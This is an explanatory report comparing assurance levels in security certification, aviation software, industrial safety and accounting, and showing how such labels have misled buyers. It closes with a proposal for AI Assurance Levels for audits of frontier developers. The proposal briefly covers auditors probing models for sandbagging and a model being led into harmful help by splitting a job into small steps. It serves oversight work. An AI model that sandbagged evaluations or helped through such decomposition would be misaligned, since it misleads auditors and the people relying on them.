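The EU's Cybersecurity Act has only three levels: "basic", "substantial" and "high". Under the consolidated text published by the European Union (2025), the level must match the risk of the product's intended use, which means both the probability of an incident and its impact. The act then sets the minimum checking for each level:

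- At "basic", the evaluator reviews the technical documentation.
- At "substantial", the evaluator checks that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether its security functions work correctly. The aim is to stop attackers with limited skills and resources.
- At "high", the evaluator also attacks the product as a skilled intruder would, which is known as penetration testing, and expects the security functions to be state of the art.

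If one of these checks doesn't suit a product, the evaluator has to substitute something equivalent.

Higher levels also require more independent assessment. Manufacturers may assess their own products only at "basic", and only if the certification scheme allows it. At "high", a national authority issues the certificate, or another body does so with the authority's approval or under powers it has delegated.

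The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) connects the EU's levels to the Common Criteria. The scheme it created, the EUCC, certifies products only at the "substantial" and "high" levels and bans self-assessment. A product's level depends on how hard the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities, which the Common Criteria grades from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high".

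An EAL4 evaluation reaches the EU's "high" band because it includes a grade 3 search. Yet the Common Criteria describes EAL4 as giving moderate to high assurance, and requires resistance only to attackers one step above the weakest. Both labels are correct under their own rules, but a buyer who knew only the word "high" would probably imagine a tougher examination. The European Commission has amended the scheme since 2024, and *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), also from the Commission, proposes replacing the act itself.

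### Aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, guidance published by the US standards organisation RTCA and recognised by aviation regulators since 2013. A separate safety assessment first assigns the software a level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how many of those need independence, meaning that someone other than the author of an item has to verify it. That person can work for the same company.

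Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives the following counts. The last column shows the strictest requirement for how much of the code the tests must exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | With independence | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |
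| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level and supports the increases in this table. Moving from Level C to Level B adds seven objectives: three on whether the software suits the computer it will run on, three on whether it can be verified, and one on decision coverage. It also adds independence for 13 objectives. Sources count the independent objectives slightly differently, so the increases are more reliable than the totals.

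The largest jump is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer mainly has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. At Level C, the developer also has to verify the detailed requirements, the software's architecture and the source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more.

The three kinds of code coverage show how a stricter rule can catch a fault that a weaker one misses. Suppose a program should deploy reverse thrust only if the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight and the pilot has pulled a lever, but the code mistakenly treats the wheel condition as true even in flight.

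Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line of code. One test on the ground with the lever pulled does that, and the program passes. Decision coverage requires the tests to produce both outcomes, so the tester adds a case on the ground without the lever pulled. The program correctly does nothing and passes again. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the tester must find a case where the lever is pulled and the wheel condition alone prevents deployment. The program has no such case, which reveals the fault.

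Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough, but LDRA, another supplier of testing tools, points out that the number of tests soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, while modified condition/decision coverage needs only 11 tests in the ideal case.

DO-178C depends heavily on work done elsewhere. Its objectives establish whether the software meets its requirements, so if the requirements overlook a hazard, a developer can satisfy every objective and still build a dangerous program. A mistake in the safety assessment is just as serious. If engineers wrongly assign Level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, the developer will do far less checking than the danger calls for and be more likely to miss critical errors.

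Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance rarely explains why meeting a given set of objectives is enough for a given level. The levels appear to rest mostly on their writers' professional judgement. That judgement may be good, but the number 71 doesn't measure safety the way a failure rate would.

### Safety functions in industrial plants

IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, uses failure rates. An IEC overview (2022) gives the example of a valve that has to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Opening the valve is a safety function, and its safety integrity level (SIL) sets how dependable it has to be. Each function has its own SIL, so one plant can have functions at several levels.

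The standard limits the probability of failure when needed for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work more often or continuously. The bands below for rarely used functions match those the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives its customers.

| Level | Factor by which the function reduces risk | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent use |
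|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For rarely used functions, the risk reduction is 1 divided by the probability of failure. Suppose a hazard would kill someone about once every 10 years without a safety function, and the operator can tolerate one death in 800 years. The function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 80, so it may fail on no more than 1 in 80 occasions, or 1.25% of the time. This puts it in SIL 1. (One caption in the IEC's overview places 80 in the SIL 2 band, but the overview's own table starts SIL 2 above 100.)

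The figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out sensor. The software company itemis explains that engineers can't meaningfully assign a probability to a mistake in a specification or in software. For those faults, IEC 61508 instead requires stricter methods of specification, design and verification as the SIL rises, much as DO-178C does.

Mistakes of this kind cause a large share of control-system incidents. The IEC cites a British study of 34 such incidents, which traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. In almost two thirds of the incidents, then, the cause was present before the system entered service. The sample is small, but the finding is a good reason not to treat a SIL 3 label as proof that a function fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

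The plant's operator usually sets the target, and the supplier designs equipment to meet it, according to a paper by ABB, a supplier. The IEC says the standard should support conformity assessment services "if required". A buyer therefore can't conclude from a safety integrity level (SIL) on a data sheet alone that an outsider checked it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants grade their checks by the level of assurance they give. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers checks on information other than past financial accounts, such as a company's sustainability report. Under this standard, an accountant or other practitioner can give either limited or reasonable assurance.

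Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make that risk acceptably low. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and does less work. That may mean examining fewer items, using quarterly figures instead of monthly ones, or relying more on questions to staff and less on tests of the company's controls. If a figure looks odd, the practitioner may only need to ask about it and judge whether the answer is plausible.

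The practitioner has to word the conclusion to reflect this difference. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner makes a positive statement that the information is prepared "in all material respects, in accordance with the applicable criteria". With limited assurance, the practitioner reports only that they found nothing in their work to suggest that the information is materially wrong.

A reader could easily mistake the second statement for the first, so a limited assurance report must state that the practitioner did less work than for reasonable assurance and that the resulting assurance is "substantially lower". It must also summarise the work done, because limited assurance ranges from just enough to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore differ more from each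 other than the stronger one differs from a reasonable assurance report.

At either level, a practitioner who finds a serious misstatement has to qualify the conclusion or reject the information outright. One report can also combine the two levels. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a sample that gives reasonable assurance on some of a company's information and limited assurance on the rest. A company can therefore pay for deeper checking where readers most need it without claiming the same depth everywhere.

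### SOC 2 reports

Technology companies often have to show customers that they protect data. In the United States, many do so with a SOC 2 report, which follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains a description of the company's system, a statement by its management and an accountant's opinion. The criteria for the report cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

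A Type 1 report describes a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). In both, the accountant judges whether the company has designed suitable controls, but for Type 2 the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout the period. The Type 2 report lists those tests and their results, as in AICPA & CIMA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023).

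For example, a company may have a rule to cancel employees' access when they leave. A Type 1 report can establish that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the accountant samples people who left during the period under review and checks whether the company cancelled their access and recorded it. A company that wrote the rule only a week earlier could pass the Type 1 check but would struggle with the Type 2 check.

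### Checking done and checking required

The table compares what the levels in each scheme mean and who is responsible for them.

| Scheme | What the level measures | Who sets it | Who checks | What a higher level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL1–7 | Checking done on a product's security claims | The developer, or the authors of a protection profile | A laboratory, whose work a certification body reviews | More design evidence, harder testing and, at most steps, a stronger attacker |
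| EU Cybersecurity Act, basic to high | Checking required by the risk of the intended use, and then done | The applicant proposes it; under the EUCC, the certification body judges whether it fits the risk | The manufacturer or an outside body at "basic"; outside bodies above that | Functional testing, then penetration testing, with more public control |
| DO-178C, levels E to A | Checking required by the consequences of failure | A separate safety assessment of the aircraft system | The developer's staff, partly independently of the authors, under an aviation authority | More objectives, independence and code coverage |
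| IEC 61508, SIL 1–4 | Dependability required of a safety function, and the rigour needed to achieve it | Usually the plant operator, from a risk assessment | The supplier, with outside assessment where required | About ten times fewer failures, and stricter development methods |
| ISAE 3000, limited or reasonable | Checking done on a company's information | The terms of the engagement, or the law | An independent practitioner | More evidence, and a positive conclusion |
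| SOC 2, Type 1 or 2 | Checking done on a company's controls | The company, often at its customers' request | An accountant | Tests of whether the controls worked over time |

A required level depends on the consequences of failure, so it doesn't rank products by quality. Level D software may be excellent, but its level is low because a fault in it would cause only minor trouble, and the airline would gain little from the extra work that Level A demands. Similarly, a SIL 4 target means that a hazard is severe, and it isn't evidence that the plant is safe until someone has shown that the equipment meets it.

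Levels that describe how much checking was done have the opposite weakness, because they don't indicate whether it was enough. An EAL2-certified product might be adequate for an office but dangerously weak for a military network. Limited assurance may suit a figure that nobody relies on, but not one that a bank uses to decide whether to grant a loan.

The EU's levels deal with both problems. The applicant must explain the intended use and its risks, the certification body considers whether the proposed level fits, and the level determines the minimum checks. This makes the label more informative, but also more dependent on the applicant describing the use honestly. If a buyer uses the product for something riskier than the applicant described, the level may no longer be high enough.

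### What makes levels comparable between firms

Making two firms' results comparable takes more than a shared word such as "high". The schemes that come closest also fix the criteria, control who may do the checking, require a clear scope and get others to accept the result.

Protection profiles are an example of fixed criteria. Without one, two products can both hold an EAL4 certificate even though their developers made very different claims. SOC 2 also has shared criteria, but each company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, so a buyer still has to read the report. ISAE 3000 sets out how practitioners should check and report, but leaves the criteria more open because they depend on the subject. If two companies measure their carbon emissions by different methods, reasonable assurance on both figures doesn't make the figures comparable.

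Under the EUCC, a laboratory tests the product, and an independent certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. An accreditation body must confirm that both are competent. Both also need authorisation to work at the "high" level, which requires the laboratory to show that it can assess resistance to skilled attackers. Certification bodies at that level assess one another, partly to check that they all work to the same standard. This matters because a weak laboratory will find fewer problems, so certificates based on its work may look better.

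For the highest grades of vulnerability analysis, 4 and 5, the EUCC also normally requires an evaluation method specific to the type of product. Such methods exist for smart cards and for devices with a protective hardware casing, such as payment terminals. Where no method exists, the certification body can go ahead only in exceptional cases and with a national authority's approval.

A certificate must also make clear whether it covers the whole product or only part of it. The seller promises to advertise the certification only for that scope, and to sell only products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years. Its holder must report any vulnerability they learn of that could affect compliance, and the certification body can then suspend or withdraw the certificate. These rules are needed in addition to a level because a deep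 evaluation loses its value once the product or the threats change.

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's certificates. All EU member states recognise certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act, and an international agreement covers Common Criteria certificates. Manufacturers save the cost of repeated evaluations, and buyers can compare products certified in different countries. But a lenient laboratory in one country can allow a weak product to be sold in all of them. The EU therefore combines recognition with accreditation and peer assessment. Labels can still be wrong despite these safeguards, and some have badly misled the people who relied on them.

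### Which of these conditions AI evaluation meets

AI evaluation mostly lacks fixed criteria. Developers use some of the same tests, such as SecureBio's virology questions, and AISI gives different models the same goal in its cyber ranges. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides which results count as dangerous. AI has no equivalent yet of a protection profile, which would set out what every frontier model has to withstand and how well.

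The companies' capability levels don't show how deeply a model was tested. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" resemble the levels in DO-178C because both sets depend on how much harm could follow. But a higher level in DO-178C requires more checking, while a higher level in OpenAI's framework mainly requires stronger safeguards.

AEF-1 is an early step toward ensuring that AI evaluators are qualified. It sets minimum conditions for independent work, but evaluators such as SecureBio self-report how they meet them. A security laboratory, by contrast, must show an accreditation body that it is competent. An accreditation body for AI might test evaluators by planting a hidden ability or flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it.

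Developers do better at stating scope, since system cards name the model and usually list the risks examined. But the released model may differ from the tested one, and a rule requiring the two to be identical would be hard to apply to a service that its developer changes every few weeks. Mutual recognition is further off. Government institutes have issued joint guidance and tested some models together, but the guidance doesn't commit them to accept one another's results.

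When a developer reports that its tests "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, the sentence has the same form as an accountant's limited assurance conclusion. Accountants who give such a conclusion must also summarise the work behind it and warn readers that a fuller examination would have given substantially more assurance. Developers could add the same two statements to their system cards without inventing a new test or waiting for an accreditation body.

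## How have assurance labels misled the people who rely on them?

Accurate wording alone may not be enough, because labels in other sectors have misled people even when every word on the certificate was true.

### A high level on a narrow question

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, then the highest level that countries in the scheme accepted from one another. Microsoft (2002) attributed it to a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". The company quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said certification at such levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases.

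Microsoft named the level in its announcement but not the protection profile, which contained the core requirements behind the certificate. The profile was the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for users it assumed to be "non-hostile and well-managed". CAPP covers accidental or casual attempts to get around security, and the NSA stated that it was not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. CAPP also assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management, which rules out ordinary use of the internet.

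In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the security researcher Jonathan Shapiro argued that an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is useless to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements behind it. If a buyer needs a program that paints the screen black, a developer could write one that very reliably paints it red and get it evaluated at EAL4. Microsoft paid for an EAL4 evaluation of Windows 2000 against the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which required only the less thorough EAL3. In Shapiro's view, buyers could therefore be quite confident that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

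Shapiro went too far in describing EAL4 as little more than paperwork. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and added its own tests where it thought coverage was inadequate. Microsoft could hardly have picked a stronger protection profile than CAPP, which Shapiro acknowledged was the most complete one then available for operating systems.

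NIAP, the US government partnership that ran the scheme, publicly disclosed limits that the assurance level alone did not show. It wrote that the system was meant for "a relatively benign environment" and that the report was not an endorsement.

The NIAP report also shows how much judgement goes into deciding that a product meets a profile. CAPP listed two ways of selecting events for the security log and, read strictly, required both. Windows 2000 had only one, but NIAP decided that CAPP was meant to require only one of them. NIAP also agreed with Microsoft that a requirement to test the underlying hardware didn't apply, because the hardware was part of the evaluated product. Both decisions seem reasonable, but a rival product that met CAPP's literal requirements would have received the same label.

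The wording of a profile can make a product sound more secure than it is. CAPP describes its intended setting as one of "moderate" risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called this a form of grade inflation and suggested that the Common Criteria community exaggerated its levels slightly for fear that people would think assurance impossibly difficult.

The countries in the scheme later moved from levels towards shared profiles. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all of them agreed that governments, manufacturers and laboratories should write profiles together, to make results more comparable and repeatable. The evaluation laboratory atsec (2012) explained that countries at the time recognised each other's certificates from EAL1 to EAL4. Under the CCRA plan, they would recognise a certificate without a shared profile only up to EAL2.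 Two countries objected to that limit, but the revised agreement of 2014 adopted it. In the United States, NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) describes testing against profiles as the normal route for products in national security systems.

This change gave up some depth for comparability, since other countries don't have to recognise the deeper work behind an EAL4 certificate that has no shared profile. Shared profiles alone wouldn't have prevented the Windows 2000 problem, because CAPP was a shared profile but didn't cover the attackers buyers faced.

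### Readers who give light checks too much credit

*Managing Expectations* (2025) tested whether readers allow for the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. MBA students, standing in for nonprofessional investors, and experienced auditors judged how confident they were in a company's sustainability information at each level. The students could tell the two levels apart, but compared with the auditors, they didn't lower their confidence enough for limited assurance. Another version of the paper reports that the students could tell the levels apart whether the company had written its report for investors or for a broader audience.

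The auditors' confidence is a sensible benchmark because they know how much less work limited assurance involves. But it doesn't measure how often the information is wrong, so the auditors may have been too doubtful rather than the students too trusting.

Other experiments have produced less consistent results, and some readers did worse than these students. In one experiment, 153 non-expert readers of environmental reports found good news less believable than bad news when nobody had checked the reports, but either limited or reasonable assurance removed the difference. In another, which used a combined report format, small changes in wording seemed to be enough to mislead investors into giving more credit to information with limited assurance than to information with reasonable assurance.

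Standard-setters have mainly tried to solve this problem by prescribing wording. That probably helps, but these readers made mistakes even when they had only two levels to tell apart, and system cards have no standard levels.

### Weak firms that want the label

A label can also attract the firms that least deserve it. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from private "trust authorities" to reassure visitors. The best known were TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a US network that handles complaints about companies.

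*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked the trust seals against data on about half a million popular sites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail sent to it. The software also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
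|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

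Edelman argues that the seal was easy to get and most valuable to sites with something to hide. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments and earned its fees from the sites it certified. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member.

TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This trend is less certain than the main result because Edelman had no data on the sites' earlier behavior and had to assume that it hadn't changed.

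TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true even if the seal attracted worse sites than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so the mismatch in scope was part of the problem, as it was with Windows 2000. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

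BBBOnLine offered a stricter alternative. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Edelman credits it with modest success, but the evidence is thin. Only three of its sites were untrustworthy, the advantage was not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with its seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than those without. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

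### Auditors whom the polluters paid

TRUSTe earned nothing from an applicant it turned away. Security laboratories have a similar incentive to please their customers. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that manufacturers could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. The best evidence on how such arrangements affect results comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India.

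Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and let each team audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for about $200 to $300, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). That was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

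The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor chosen for it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
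- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent technicians to a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of audits there falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% were.

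Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply in other sectors. Gujarat had two advantages that AI evaluation often lacks. A second team could measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was wrong, and the regulator could punish a plant for a bad result. With AI, a second evaluator can rerun a question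 set if the developer has kept the same version of the model. But it is much harder to tell whether red-teamers found nothing because the model was safe or because they didn't try very hard.

Still, the trial is strong evidence against relying on professional standards alone. Gujarat's auditors were qualified, had limited workloads and could lose their certification, yet nearly a third of their audits were false passes. AI developers currently choose most of their own outside evaluators. The independence of those evaluators shouldn't have to depend on their good character, although this arrangement doesn't mean that they falsify results.

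### Levels that promise more than tests can show

Even an honest, well-paid checker can't confirm a claim that no feasible test could support. SIL 4, the top level for industrial safety functions, at its strictest allows one dangerous failure in a billion hours of continuous use, or about 114,000 years.

Demonstrating such a rate takes even longer. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

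P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

To have 95% confidence that a system's true failure rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run of length t, long enough that a system with failure rate λ would get through it only 5% of the time. Then e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t is about 3/λ.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Failure-free testing needed on one system | On 1,000 systems at once |
|---|---|---|
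| 1 in 100,000 hours (upper limit for SIL 1) | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (upper limit for SIL 3) | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours (strictest end of SIL 4) | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If the software fails once during the test and the developer repairs it, the repaired software is a new version, and the hours of testing on the old one no longer count in full. The hours are also weak evidence unless the test conditions resemble real use.

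Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and examined two possible ways around it. One is to extrapolate reliability from the fall in failures as developers repair faults, but this still requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in 100 million uses. But separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so nobody can assume the failures are independent.

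Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose someone starts with no particular view of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. On a standard calculation, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

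People who write safety standards would reply that they don't rely on testing alone, since higher levels also require stricter development methods. This is sensible, because a review can find faults that would take centuries to appear in a test, as well as mistakes in the specification, which testing against that specification can't reveal.

There is much less evidence that each step up a scale reduces dangerous software faults by any particular amount. Ladkin (2005) thinks engineers should give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic about measurement and shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore argues that where engineers can measure reliability, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss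 chances to reduce the risk.

Strict methods are probably better than lax ones, but the numbers attached to the highest assurance levels are targets, and nobody has confirmed that software meets them.

### Where graded checking seems to have worked

Aviation is the usual example of success. Developers have followed versions of DO-178 since the early 1980s, and code that failed to meet its requirements has very rarely caused a fatal airliner accident. The standard's software levels have probably contributed to this record.

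Aviation also has many other protections. Authorities approve each aircraft design, critical systems have backups, and pilots can often take over when something fails. Independent investigators publish what they learn from accidents, and regulators can order every airline to repair the same fault. These protections make it very hard to tell how much the levels contributed.

The levels also did little to prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Flight-control software followed its requirements and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous this would be and expected pilots to respond faster than they did. Checking the code more thoroughly against those requirements would not have revealed the mistake.

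Common Criteria evaluations have brought some benefits too. Manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies told GAO that evaluations had found flaws, which manufacturers then fixed, and had improved how manufacturers developed their products. Most of these people had a stake in the scheme, and GAO found that nobody had measured how effective it was. The Gujarat trial provides better evidence that checking can work, because the new system reduced pollution as well as false reports.

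### Lessons for a new scale

An AI assurance label should always appear with its scope and the type of attacker assumed in the evaluation. A "high assurance" rating for resistance to casual misuse is little evidence that a model is safe from a well-funded group that has stolen the weights. A short phrase such as "public version, novice attackers, biological weapons only" would help most readers more than another level on the scale. The phrase should be part of the label so that readers don't have to find the evaluation's assumptions in a separate report, as Windows 2000 buyers did.

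The scale's designers should also test the labels on buyers, journalists and officials before adopting them. This would be cheap compared with a single audit. If readers treat the bottom level as a general sign of safety, the designers should rename it or drop it.

A voluntary scale needs an entry level that a careless developer would struggle to reach. Otherwise, the developers with the most to gain from unearned trust may be the first to apply. Edelman could detect this problem by comparing hundreds of certified sites with half a million others, but there are too few frontier AI developers for a statistical comparison. The scale's operators would have to look for the problem case by case, and publish the labels they refuse and withdraw as well as those they grant.

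Some of the checks also need to be verified. Operators could have a second team repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat, and make the evaluator's future work depend on the results. Developers would have to keep the tested version of each model available so that the tests could be repeated.

Finally, no level should imply a failure rate that its tests can't support. If an evaluator makes 10,000 independent attempts to get a harmful reply and never succeeds, the arithmetic used for SIL 4 gives 95% confidence only that the model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that received a million similar requests a day could still give 300 harmful replies.

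## How would AI Assurance Levels work?

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. An auditor would state a level in each report so that readers know how far they can rely on its conclusions. Brundage once headed policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits.

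The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for it. They call the levels "preliminary sketches" and expect a future oversight body to define them more precisely.

### Judging a company from one part of it

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusions about a company from an accurate assessment of one of its systems. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and designed AI Assurance Levels largely to prevent it. An auditor might focus on a well-controlled flagship product and overlook a riskier internal model, or focus on a secure public service and overlook poorly guarded model weights. Configuration drift can also lead to this error.

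Another form of the error arises when parts that are safe on their own combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with the same job when software splits it into many small steps. The error can also make a company look worse than it is, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal undisclosed training runs. Knowing who wrote a risk report, and what pressure they were under, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

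### The four levels

Each level includes the access given at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with their written reasoning and token probabilities; the option to switch filters off | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
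| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, without safeguards if needed; samples of training and test logs | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data and detailed computing records | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
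| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities on one system, does some red-teaming and reads what the company provides, taking the company's statements largely on trust. It might conclude that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor can find capabilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will probably miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and it can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe.

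An AAL-1 auditor can rule out only simple abstraction errors, such as mistaking the bare model for the whole product. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call this work an audit. Fortune (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

An AAL-2 auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, uses the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and compares release records with what staff say in interviews. It also checks statistically that the model it tested is the one the company has deployed, which rules out some configuration drift. It might conclude that it reproduced the company's capability results and that staff followed the release procedure.

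This would expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. But the auditor would still assume that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

AAL-3 is the first level designed to catch deliberate deception. The audit covers the whole company, and auditors follow major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen. They also track what the company's chips were doing, which is called compute accounting. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its records account for 97% of their use over a month. The remaining 3% equals 3,000 chips running all month. The auditor can rule out a secret training run larger than that, but not a smaller one. An AAL-3 auditor would therefore conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size.

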